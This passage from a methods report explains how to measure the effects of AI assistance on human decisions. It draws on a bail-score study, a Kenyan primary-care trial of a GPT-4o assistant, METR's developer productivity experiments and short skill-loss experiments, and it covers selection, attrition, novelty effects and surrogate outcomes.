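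Random assignment helps because both halves contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. The judge either releases such a person, in which case the good outcome is visible, or sets bail needlessly. So each additional harmless release means one fewer needless bail. Suppose the results per 100 defendants were these:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
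| Released, no new arrest | 60 | 63 |
| Released, new arrest | 20 | 18 |
| Cash bail | 20 | 19 |

With the score, there are two fewer harmful releases and three fewer needless bails, so five fewer mistakes. The total number of mistakes remains unknown, because the 20 people who got bail without the score might all have stayed out of trouble, or none of them might have. If a needless bail is ℓ times as bad as a harmful release, the general formula is

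change in harm = change in harmful releases − ℓ × change in harmless releases

which here gives −2 − 3ℓ, an improvement for any positive ℓ.

The AI never decided alone in the trial, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. Suppose it disagreed with the judge about 30 defendants in 100. It recommended bail for 20 people whom the judge released, and 15 of them stayed out of trouble. Following the AI would have added 15 mistakes and avoided 5, for a net increase of 10. For the other 10 defendants, the AI recommended release and the judge set bail, so researchers don't know how they would have behaved if released. The AI would have made 10 fewer mistakes than the judge in this group if all of them would have stayed out of trouble, and 10 more if all would have been arrested. Across both groups, the AI alone would therefore have made between 0 and 20 more mistakes than the judge.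 The range narrows as the AI and the judge agree more often, and combining both halves of the trial can narrow it further.

The published results cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Seeing the score made the judge agree with its recommendation about 6 percentage points more often, but it did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions. The judge alone was preferable to the score alone if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The score came from a simple formula based on age and criminal history. An older language model, Llama 3, also recommended too much bail when given the same information. Neither result is much evidence of how current models would do.

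The method judges every decision by what would have happened after release. If someone would commit a new crime with or without bail, setting bail counts as correct even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. The paper acknowledges this and explains that accounting for the outcomes both with and without bail generally requires stronger assumptions.

Judges may notice things that never enter the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for how well an algorithm would perform when this happens. To get a single figure instead of a range, researchers must assume that, among defendants with the same records, whether the outcome is observed is unrelated to what it would be. They must also assume that every type of defendant has some chance of being released.

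Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use a trial of one AI model to estimate a range for the average outcome under a newer, untried model. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that people rely more on a more accurate model, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but can't prove them. In a simulation based partly on the Wisconsin data, they placed the average outcome under a retrained model between 0.62 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true simulated value was 0.73, and an earlier method gave a range three times as wide. Their method requires knowing the right answer for every case, so it suits diagnosis better than bail decisions.

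### Outcomes and ratings in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured both patients' outcomes and experts' opinions. They ran a randomized trial at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They randomized officers instead of patients to avoid carryover from one case to the next. Of 103 officers, 52 used a records system with an assistant called AI Consult and 51 used the same system without it. AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked what officers entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

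The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and at least two doctors from a panel of six reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

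Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower in the AI group. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly worse for the AI group. The main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, gave 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

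The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, the AI group had 329 patients and the control group 24. At Pipeline, the AI group had 90 and the control group 585. If failures are more common at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw figures partly compare one clinic with another. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can hide a benefit:

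| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 22 of 1,250 (1.8%) | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic largely removes that distortion. Adjusting for officer also stops a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the totals. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but the statistical model pulls clinics' estimates towards one another, so they are not independent. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or report the number of failures at each clinic, so the explanation given here is an inference.

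The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned for 9,000 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was the planned 2%, although the researchers write that failures were rarer than expected. The main problem is that they designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and the estimated reduction was about a quarter. Missing data could also matter, because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and each group had only about 100 failures.

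Expert ratings favoured the AI group much more clearly. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. On all three, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the raters did not know whether an officer had used AI.

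But the panel rated decisions as they appeared in the notes, and the AI had helped to write some of those notes, since officers could copy its suggestions into the record. An officer who would have given the same drug anyway might get a higher rating because the note now explained the choice well. Hiding the group labels from raters doesn't remove that advantage. Higher ratings could also reflect better thinking, because an officer who has to consider a second diagnosis may treat the patient differently. The trial can't separate these two explanations. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, also relied on reviews of records.

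Prescribing is harder to improve with good wording, and the evidence on it was mixed. Among patients with a fever, correct use of antibiotics did not differ clearly between the groups, but the comparison included only 315 patients, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, according to an analysis the researchers added after the trial.

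The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant showed a red signal, and rated 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28%. This kind of review tells researchers more about how people use AI than a rating of the finished note does, because it shows how the officer responded to each piece of advice. The results also suggest that the officers could have benefited more from the tool.

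Several features of the trial probably made any benefit harder to detect. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a software fault briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the AI. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its staff feedback, so there was less room for improvement than at many clinics. Many primary care patients recover whatever the officer decides, and detecting an effect on rarer outcomes such as hospitalization and death would have required more than 100,000 patients. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. The trial did not test officers without the assistant afterwards, so it cannot show how three months of use affected their own judgment.

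### Building a test that lasts a year

A study of long-run effects needs a measure of decision quality that stays comparable over time. A good option is to have participants judge real, anonymized past cases for which the right answer is known from later tests or from experts who worked without AI. Clinical records can supplement these cases but can't replace them, because the mix of patients changes over the year and the AI may have written part of the record.

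Each session needs new cases that are as hard as the old ones. Otherwise, a change in difficulty can be mistaken for a change in decision quality. If nurses average 70% on the January cases and the December cases are six points easier, their average will rise to 76% even if their skill hasn't changed. Researchers can still compare the nurses with a control group that took the same tests, but they can't tell whether either group improved or declined.

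Researchers can first test a large pool of cases on similar professionals who are not in the trial, then use the results to divide the cases into three sets, A, B and C, matched by topic and difficulty. Matching is never exact, so they also rotate the sets. Within each arm of the trial, a random third of people take the sets in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each set then appears equally often at every session, so differences in difficulty even out. Colleagues may still discuss the cases, so it is safer to keep a fourth set that nobody sees until the final session. The cases should also stay off the internet, where a future version of the AI could be trained on the answers.

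The test needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a test of 60 typical cases will include only about six of its mistakes, too few to show whether people catch them. A better test might have 40 cases where the AI is right and 20 where it is wrong, with separate scores for each. Suppose two groups of nurses take this test with the assistant:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Test as given | Weighted to real use |
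|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who check the AI | 90% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| Nurses who defer to it | 95% | 30% | 73% | 88.5% |

The fourth column exaggerates the harm from deferring because the test contains so many AI errors. The last column uses the everyday mix of 90% correct advice and 10% errors, and the two groups are almost level. But nurses who defer would do much worse if the assistant became less reliable or made its mistakes on the sickest patients.

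The errors should be ones the AI has made. Wang and Baiocchi describe running a tool silently, which means recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. Doing this on past cases would produce real mistakes. Researchers can store the AI's answers and show everyone the same ones. Most of the film experiments did this, after live requests to the AI had at first failed about 10% of the time.

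A test full of errors could change how people treat the tool. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Researchers could reduce this effect by keeping the sessions short and infrequent, mixing the errors in at random and holding back the results until the study ends.

Cases the AI gets wrong are useful even in a test that people take without its help. Suppose that after a year the nurses who used the assistant do as well as the control group on cases the AI gets right, but worse on cases it gets wrong. This would suggest that the nurses had picked up the AI's mistakes, since a general loss of skill would probably lower both scores.

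## Selection: who joins, who stays and who is counted

Even a well-designed test measures only the people who take it. In the invented hospital trial, some nurses would refuse to join, some would leave before December, and the researchers might exclude others for careless answers. If this selection happens before random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, and the result is still sound for the people who joined, though perhaps not for anyone else. Selection after assignment can make the groups differ, so the result may be wrong even for the trial's own participants.

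### Who volunteers, and which work they bring

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes how a trial lost many of the people and tasks most important to it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has run two experiments on whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. The experiments measured speed, but a study of decision quality would face the same problem. In both experiments, developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

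The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

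Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on five of them and five hours on the other five, so it would cut her total time by 30%. If she withholds four of the tasks on which AI saves five hours, the trial would measure an average saving of only 17%. That is correct for the six tasks she submitted but far below the effect on all her work. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

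This argument assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them, and TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for that in METR's published data. Before assignment, developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. AI reduced task time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, by 5% on the other tasks and by 6% overall. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half had gains like the largest in the data, the estimated time saving rose to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured large effects, so the 20% indicates how much selection could matter and isn't an estimate of AI's actual effect.

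The direction of the bias is harder to predict in a study of lasting effects on judgment. Nurses who refuse to work without the assistant may be the ones whose unassisted skill has fallen most, in which case the trial would understate the harm. Or they may never have been confident without help. Researchers could learn something about the bias by offering a short paid test to everyone they invite and comparing the scores of those who join the trial with the scores of those who decline.

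METR lists several possible remedies, most of which have drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments should attract more of the reluctant developers, but a short experiment can't measure the effects of a year of use. Having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably deter more developers, and the estimate would be less precise. Questionnaires and records of ordinary AI use don't require anyone to work without AI, but they lack a randomized comparison. METR also plans to keep testing what AI agents can do by themselves, which provides only indirect evidence about productivity.

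METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026), and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The answers also rely on memory and guesswork, and developers in the first experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, but if the figure is even roughly right, a year-long trial without AI would be expensive to staff.

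Another remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. Each had eight hours of active working time and used one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

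Participants in METR's pilot couldn't withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI. The trade-off was that METR could compare a newer AI with an older one, but not either with no AI. A trial of decision quality could accept the same limitation by giving everyone an assistant and randomizing whether it shows its answer or the evidence first.

People with AI take on work they would otherwise have left undone. METR shows in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) that AI's measured benefit can differ substantially depending on whether it is measured on old tasks, on new tasks or by the value of the work. Nurses with an assistant might similarly take on harder patients, which is another reason to judge everyone on a common set of test cases.

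### Exclusions made after assignment

Researchers often discard participants who pay no attention or can't do the task. If the rule for discarding them depends on something the AI could have changed, it will remove different kinds of people from the AI group and the control group. This happened in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. People in that experiment lost an AI assistant without warning and then solved fewer problems than people who had never had one. All three of their experiments tested problem-solving, not professional decisions.

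The experiment began with 354 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of these, 191 had the AI assistant for the first 12 fraction problems and 163 did not. To be included in the results, participants had to pass an attention check and solve at least three of those 12 problems. People with the assistant could get three right by asking it for the answers, because it already had the solutions. The results include 185 of the 191 people in the AI group (97%) but only 120 of the 163 controls (74%). The exclusions probably removed many people who were bad at fractions from the control average but left similar people in the AI average.

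On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, participants remaining in the AI group solved 57% and the remaining controls solved 74%. The AI group skipped 20% and the controls skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion rule may have inflated the performance gap.

A trimming bound shows how much of the gap the rule could explain. The method assumes that anyone who passed the filter as a control would also have passed it with AI. The remaining AI group then consists of people who would have passed either way, plus some who passed only because they had the AI. If r is the share of each group that passed, the share of the remaining AI group that passed only because of the AI is

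(r with AI − r without AI) / r with AI = (0.969 − 0.736) / 0.969 = 0.24

or about 44 people. Nobody knows which 44 they are, so the method considers both extremes. If they were the lowest scorers and all scored zero, the average for the rest would be 0.57/0.76, or 75%, about the same as the controls' 74%. If they were the highest scorers and all had perfect scores, the average for the rest would be (0.57 − 0.24)/0.76, or 43%. So among people who would have passed either way, the AI's effect could be anything from a loss of 31 percentage points to a gain of one, before allowing for chance.

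This illustration is based on the published averages, and Liu and colleagues did not run this analysis themselves. The number of zero scores it depends on is plausible, because with only three problems, the published average and standard deviation imply that between about 20% and 31% of the AI group solved none of them.

The truth is probably closer to the favourable end of that range. Someone who couldn't have solved three of the first 12 problems unaided, even though four needed only one step, would probably have done badly on the last three as well. But removing the lowest scorers may also remove people who could do fractions and gave up because they had lost the AI. Giving up for that reason is part of the effect under study. Experiment 1 is therefore compatible with no effect but doesn't show that there was none.

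A simpler solution is an intention-to-treat comparison, which discards nobody. If everyone the rule discarded had scored zero, the averages would have been 55% with AI and 54% without it.

For Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and gave them three easy problems before the assistant appeared. They excluded people who failed the attention check or solved none of the three, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. On the final unassisted problems, the AI group solved 71% and the controls 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), down from 0.45 in Experiment 1. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), though this could easily be due to chance.

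Experiment 2 gives the better estimate because it was larger and its groups were more comparable, although removing the controls' sidebar may also have narrowed the gap. The gap was similar (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three early problems, though the published participant counts for that analysis are slightly inconsistent.

Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions. After one practice question, 201 people answered five questions with or without AI and then three more without it. The researchers again excluded people who failed the attention check or the practice question, leaving 168. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the controls 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.73). The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and on that measure the AI group skipped 8% and the controls 1%.

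As a check, Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group so that both groups had 83 people, and the gap persisted. But the groups had started at different sizes, so the comparison should have used the share of each group that remained, which was 82% for the AI group and 86% for the controls. A trimming bound would therefore remove about four controls. Even if all four had perfect scores, removing them would lower the control average only from 89% to 88%, so exclusions can't explain this result.

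Together, the experiments are good evidence that a short period of AI help can reduce performance immediately afterwards, though by less than Experiment 1 suggested. Liu and colleagues note that the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and the assistant gave complete answers on demand. They don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade. They also caution against generalizing the results to all tasks.

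### People who leave before the final test

With a delayed test, participants also have to come back. Attrition is the loss of participants or cases between assignment and measurement, and it distorts the results most when the groups lose different kinds of people. In METR's second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI is too low, which makes AI look less helpful than it was.

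Attrition is possible even in a 15-minute study. Across their three experiments, Liu and colleagues report 644 people in the AI groups and 578 in the control groups. If each person had an equal chance of being in either group, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so it may well be due to chance. But some people may have left when they learned they would have to do fractions by hand, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many people started and then quit.

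Over a year, the losses could be much larger. Suppose that 75 of the 100 nurses with the assistant take the December test, and that more of the weaker ones are missing:

| Nurses with the assistant | Started | Took the December test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half in January | 50 | 45 | 85 |
| Weaker half in January | 50 | 30 | 75 |

In the assistant group, 75 nurses took the test and averaged 81 correct cases in a hundred. In the control group, 90 nurses took it, 45 from each half, and they averaged 84. The assistant therefore appears to have lowered the average by three.

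That estimate is sound if leaving was unrelated to how well the nurses would have scored, an assumption statisticians call "missing completely at random". The table makes this hard to believe. A weaker assumption, called "missing at random", is that within each half, the nurses who left would have scored about the same as those who stayed. Researchers can then give the two halves equal weight, which lowers the assistant group's average to 80 and raises the estimated loss to four cases. They can make this correction only because everyone took a test in January.

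The remaining possibility is that nurses left for reasons connected with their December performance that the January test couldn't capture. For example, nurses who sensed they had become dependent on the assistant might have avoided a test without it. Researchers can't tell from the scores of those who stayed whether this happened, so they have to ask how different the missing scores could be.

If the missing nurses could have scored anything from 0 to 100, the effect could range from a loss of 25 cases to a gain of 10, which is too wide a range to be useful. If it is reasonable to assume that the missing nurses in each group would have averaged between 70 and 90, the range narrows to a loss of about six cases at one end and a gain of less than one at the other. Researchers can also calculate what the missing nurses would have had to score for there to be no effect. If the missing controls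 would have averaged 84, like the rest of their group, the 25 nurses missing from the assistant group would have had to average 93. Few people would find that plausible, because it is 12 more than the average for the nurses in that group who took the test.

Trimming bounds work here too. More controls took the test, so the method removes a sixth of them to match the assistant group's rate of 75%. If the control scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, removing the lowest or highest sixth moves their average by 3.6 cases, so the effect lies between a loss of 6.6 cases and a gain of 0.6. This range applies only to nurses who would have taken the test in either group. It also assumes that the assistant never kept anyone in the trial who would otherwise have left, which is doubtful if some nurses stayed because they liked the tool. Allowing for chance would widen all these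 ranges.

When the outcome is rare, losing even a small share of participants matters. The Kenyan clinic trial lost touch with about 1% of its patients. If treatment had failed for all the missing patients in the AI group and none in the control group, the failure rates would have been 3.4% with AI and 2.0% without it. In the opposite case, they would have been 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing patients could have changed which group looked better in the raw figures.

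Preventing attrition is usually better than correcting for it. Researchers can pay people for completing the final test, keep it short and invite nurses who have changed jobs. If some nurses are still missing, researchers can pick ten of the 25 at random and try much harder to reach them. If all ten take the test, their scores give an unbiased but imprecise estimate for the other 15.

### Why heavy users and light users are hard to compare

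Comparing heavy and light users of the AI after a trial can mislead, because the two groups may have differed in skill from the start. Suppose a year with the assistant has no effect on the nurses' unassisted scores, and that strong nurses average 85 and weak ones 75. If four in five heavy users are weak and four in five light users are strong, heavy users will average 77 and light users 83, a six-point gap that exists only because weaker nurses asked for more help. The bias could run the other way if the most capable nurses were quickest to adopt the tool.

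Experiment 2 by Liu and colleagues shows clear signs of this kind of selection. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final unassisted problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or explanations (27%) solved 76%, and those who said they had not used the AI (12%) solved 89%. The controls solved 77%. This pattern could also mean that asking for answers does harm and that hints are safe.

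But the people who ignored the AI had practised without it, like the controls, and still scored 12 points higher. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their skill, and it is more likely that people who were already good at fractions saw no need for help. The groups did not differ significantly on the early problems, but those were three easy questions, on which competent and excellent people would score about the same. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

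Researchers sometimes try to solve the problem by matching. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 132 people to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using a list of clues. Participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with optional help if they were in an AI group, and then alone again. The researchers matched 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with people who had used no AI but had performed similarly at the start. In the final phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the matched group placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds.

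Matching removes differences in starting performance, but people can still diverge later. Someone who gets tired or loses interest during the 20 minutes may ask for more help and also do worse afterwards, even if the help does no harm.

The experiment did randomize how much help each request gave, and that comparison produced less dramatic results. People whose requests revealed three positions later performed about as well as people who had no AI. People whose requests revealed only one position did worse than those without AI, but the evidence is suggestive at best (p = 0.08), since a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the help had no effect. The harm was clearer (p below 0.05) among people who had started with low scores. Grouping people by starting score is fairer than comparing heavy and light users, because the AI could not have affected the starting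 scores. But this was one of several subgroup comparisons, and when there are enough of them, one will often pass the usual threshold by chance.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) instead randomized the penalty for using help. Their 124 participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. One group lost 0.1 points for each position they revealed, another lost 0.18, and a third had no AI. As with randomized encouragement, researchers can compare the groups as assigned without explaining why some people asked for more help.

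People in the cheap-help group made an average of 6.67 requests, and those in the expensive-help group made 3.33. This difference is uncertain because individual use varied so much, and it was significant only in a one-sided test that accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. From the first phase to the last, people improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference in improvement between cheap help and no AI was also significant only by that lenient standard.

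In the final phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, and the clearest difference was in speed. People who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI and 87 for those with expensive help. The randomized comparison therefore suggests that cheap help left people slower, but it shows no sign of harm to decision quality if that means correctness.

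Wu and colleagues base their stronger claims on comparisons that were not randomized. In the final phase, people who had requested help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The latter group included 33 people who could have requested help but chose not to. Once the researchers accounted for starting ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people improved. People who worked alone longer before asking improved more, but the researchers describe this as an association, not an effect.

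The experiment also had a mild version of the exclusion problem. The researchers excluded eight people whose reports of using the AI did not match the computer's records, and this rule could apply only to the groups with AI. If those eight were generally careless, removing them made the AI groups look slightly better.

In principle, we could use the price difference to estimate how much harm each request does. People with cheap help made 3.34 more requests than people with expensive help and improved by 0.34 fewer objects per minute, a loss of about 0.1 objects per minute for each extra request. But the margin of error on that estimate is very large, because the experiment barely established that the price changed how often people asked. A trial with more people and a much wider range of prices, perhaps from free to nearly prohibitive, would be more informative.

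## Novelty, habit and tools that change during the study

The assistant's effect in January might differ from its effect in December, even if every nurse in the invented trial stayed all year. By December the nurses would have got used to it, and the supplier would probably have replaced the AI model behind it at least once. A single measurement can't show which of these changes mattered, and the hospital needs to know because some changes will continue after the study and others won't.

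### Five ways an effect can change

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that comes from a tool being new and fades as people get used to it. Nurses may read every suggestion in the first week and barely glance at them by the sixth. They may also learn to use the tool better, or come to rely on it more and check its advice less. Their own skill may improve or decline. The supplier may also replace the model.

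The invented figures below assume that only one of these things is happening at a time. They show how many more cases in 100 the nurses with the assistant would get right than nurses who never had it.

| | Week 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nurses learn to use the tool | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliance grows | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Skill shrinks | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
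| A better model arrives in month 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A trial that tested people only in December would find a gain of four cases every time. Over the following year, the gain should hold steady if novelty has worn off, but it may keep falling if nurses are losing skill.

More frequent testing separates most of these patterns, but growing reliance and declining skill can produce the same curve. To distinguish them, researchers need some test cases where the AI is wrong and others that nurses judge without it. If only reliance has grown, nurses will accept more bad advice but do as well as before on their own. If skill has declined, their unassisted scores will fall too. The two may also occur together, since a nurse who stops checking the AI gets less practice.

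Companies that run experiments on websites have studied novelty more than anyone else. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Microsoft changed a mail button on msn.com. Clicks on the button rose at first, apparently because confused users were checking whether it worked, and then fell day by day as they learned what it did. Researchers who ran such an experiment for only a few days might have counted the extra clicks as a success.

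*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most agreed that novelty effects are common but that an effect seldom changes from good to bad or the reverse. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data supported the same decision as two months of data. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

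These results are only mildly reassuring for a study of judgment. Two months is short, and most website changes don't take over work that people would otherwise practise. The exceptions also tended to involve quality, which people may take a while to notice. When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant, people put more effort into refining their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

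### Testing everyone on the same day

A study that follows one group over time has trouble separating the effects of longer use from those of other changes during the same period. Suppose the nurses get 86% of cases right with the assistant in their first week and 90% in December. By then they have had months of practice with it, but the supplier has also upgraded the model and the hospital may have changed its guidelines.

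Google had the same problem when it studied whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). The researchers found it practically impossible to adjust statistically for everything else that changed over several months, so they changed the design of the experiment.

One group of users saw the new version of the page throughout. Every day, the researchers drew a new random group from the users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so any difference in how often they clicked came from what they had seen before. Repeating the comparison daily showed how that difference changed over time. Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level and then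 settled there.

Hohnhold and colleagues also compared the groups after the experiment, when everyone saw the same version again. Any remaining difference came from past exposure, as it would if all the nurses took a final test without the assistant. The findings led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

A hospital can't recruit new users every day, but it can randomize when people start using the assistant. Suppose the researchers divide the 200 nurses at random into four groups. One group starts in January, one in May and one in September, while the last has no access before a test in December. All the nurses take the test on the same day and judge the same cases. A random half of each group works with the current version of the assistant, and the other half works without it.

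| Start date | Months of use | Score with the assistant | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | 90 | 80 |
| May | 7 | 91 | 82 |
| September | 3 | 91 | 83 |
| Day of the test | 0 | 88 | 84 |

The season, the guidelines and the model are now the same for everyone. Nurses using the assistant for the first time score 88 and the January group scores 90, so 11 months of use has added two cases. The January group improved by four cases in total, from 86 to 90. The other two cases come from the better model and anything else that changed during the year.

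The table also suggests that nurses got better at using the assistant in the first three months, while their unassisted skill declined slowly all year. But each average is based on only 25 nurses, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance, and a real trial would need many more people.

Another limitation of same-day testing is that people who have used the assistant longer must also have started earlier. The January group has therefore used early versions of the model that the September group never saw. If the January version made a lot of mistakes, the nurses who began with it may still distrust the assistant in December.

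Researchers can look for this by testing on several dates. The January group reaches five months of use in June, and the May group reaches it in October. On each date, researchers can compare that group's unassisted scores with those of nurses who are still waiting to start. If the June and October gaps differ by more than chance would explain, something besides length of use is affecting them.

*Novelty and Primacy*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes a quicker method that needs only one start date, but acknowledges that seasonal changes can distort the method's estimates of user learning. The researchers rarely found this to be a serious problem in their own experiments, but it would be harder to dismiss in a study of an AI assistant whose supplier replaces the model every few months.

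### Predicting the long run from early measures

Researchers who can't wait a year may look for a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts the long-run outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early measures into a "surrogate index". Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) summarize the method in *From More to Better*. Researchers first use existing data to learn how the early measures relate to the long-run outcome, then apply that relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

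In simplified notation, let S be the early measures, X a person's background and Y the long-run outcome. The index is the average long-run outcome among people with the same early measures and background:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The predicted long-run effect of AI is then the average index in the AI group minus the average index in the control group. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method, which are random assignment or something equivalent, surrogacy, and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know S and X, knowing whether someone had the AI doesn't help predict Y. Comparability means that the relationship found in the existing data holds in the experiment.

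AI assistance could easily violate the surrogacy assumption. Suppose hospital records show that, among nurses without AI, each extra case right in March goes with 0.8 extra cases right in December. In the trial, nurses using the assistant get five more cases right in March than the control group, so the index predicts that they will get four more right in December. But if they take the December test without AI, they could actually get four fewer right than the control group. The prediction could fail because March scores in the hospital records reflect nurses' own knowledge, which lasts, while scores earned with the assistant partly reflect the AI's answers. Two nurses who both score 85 in March, one with the AI and one without, may therefore score very differently in December.

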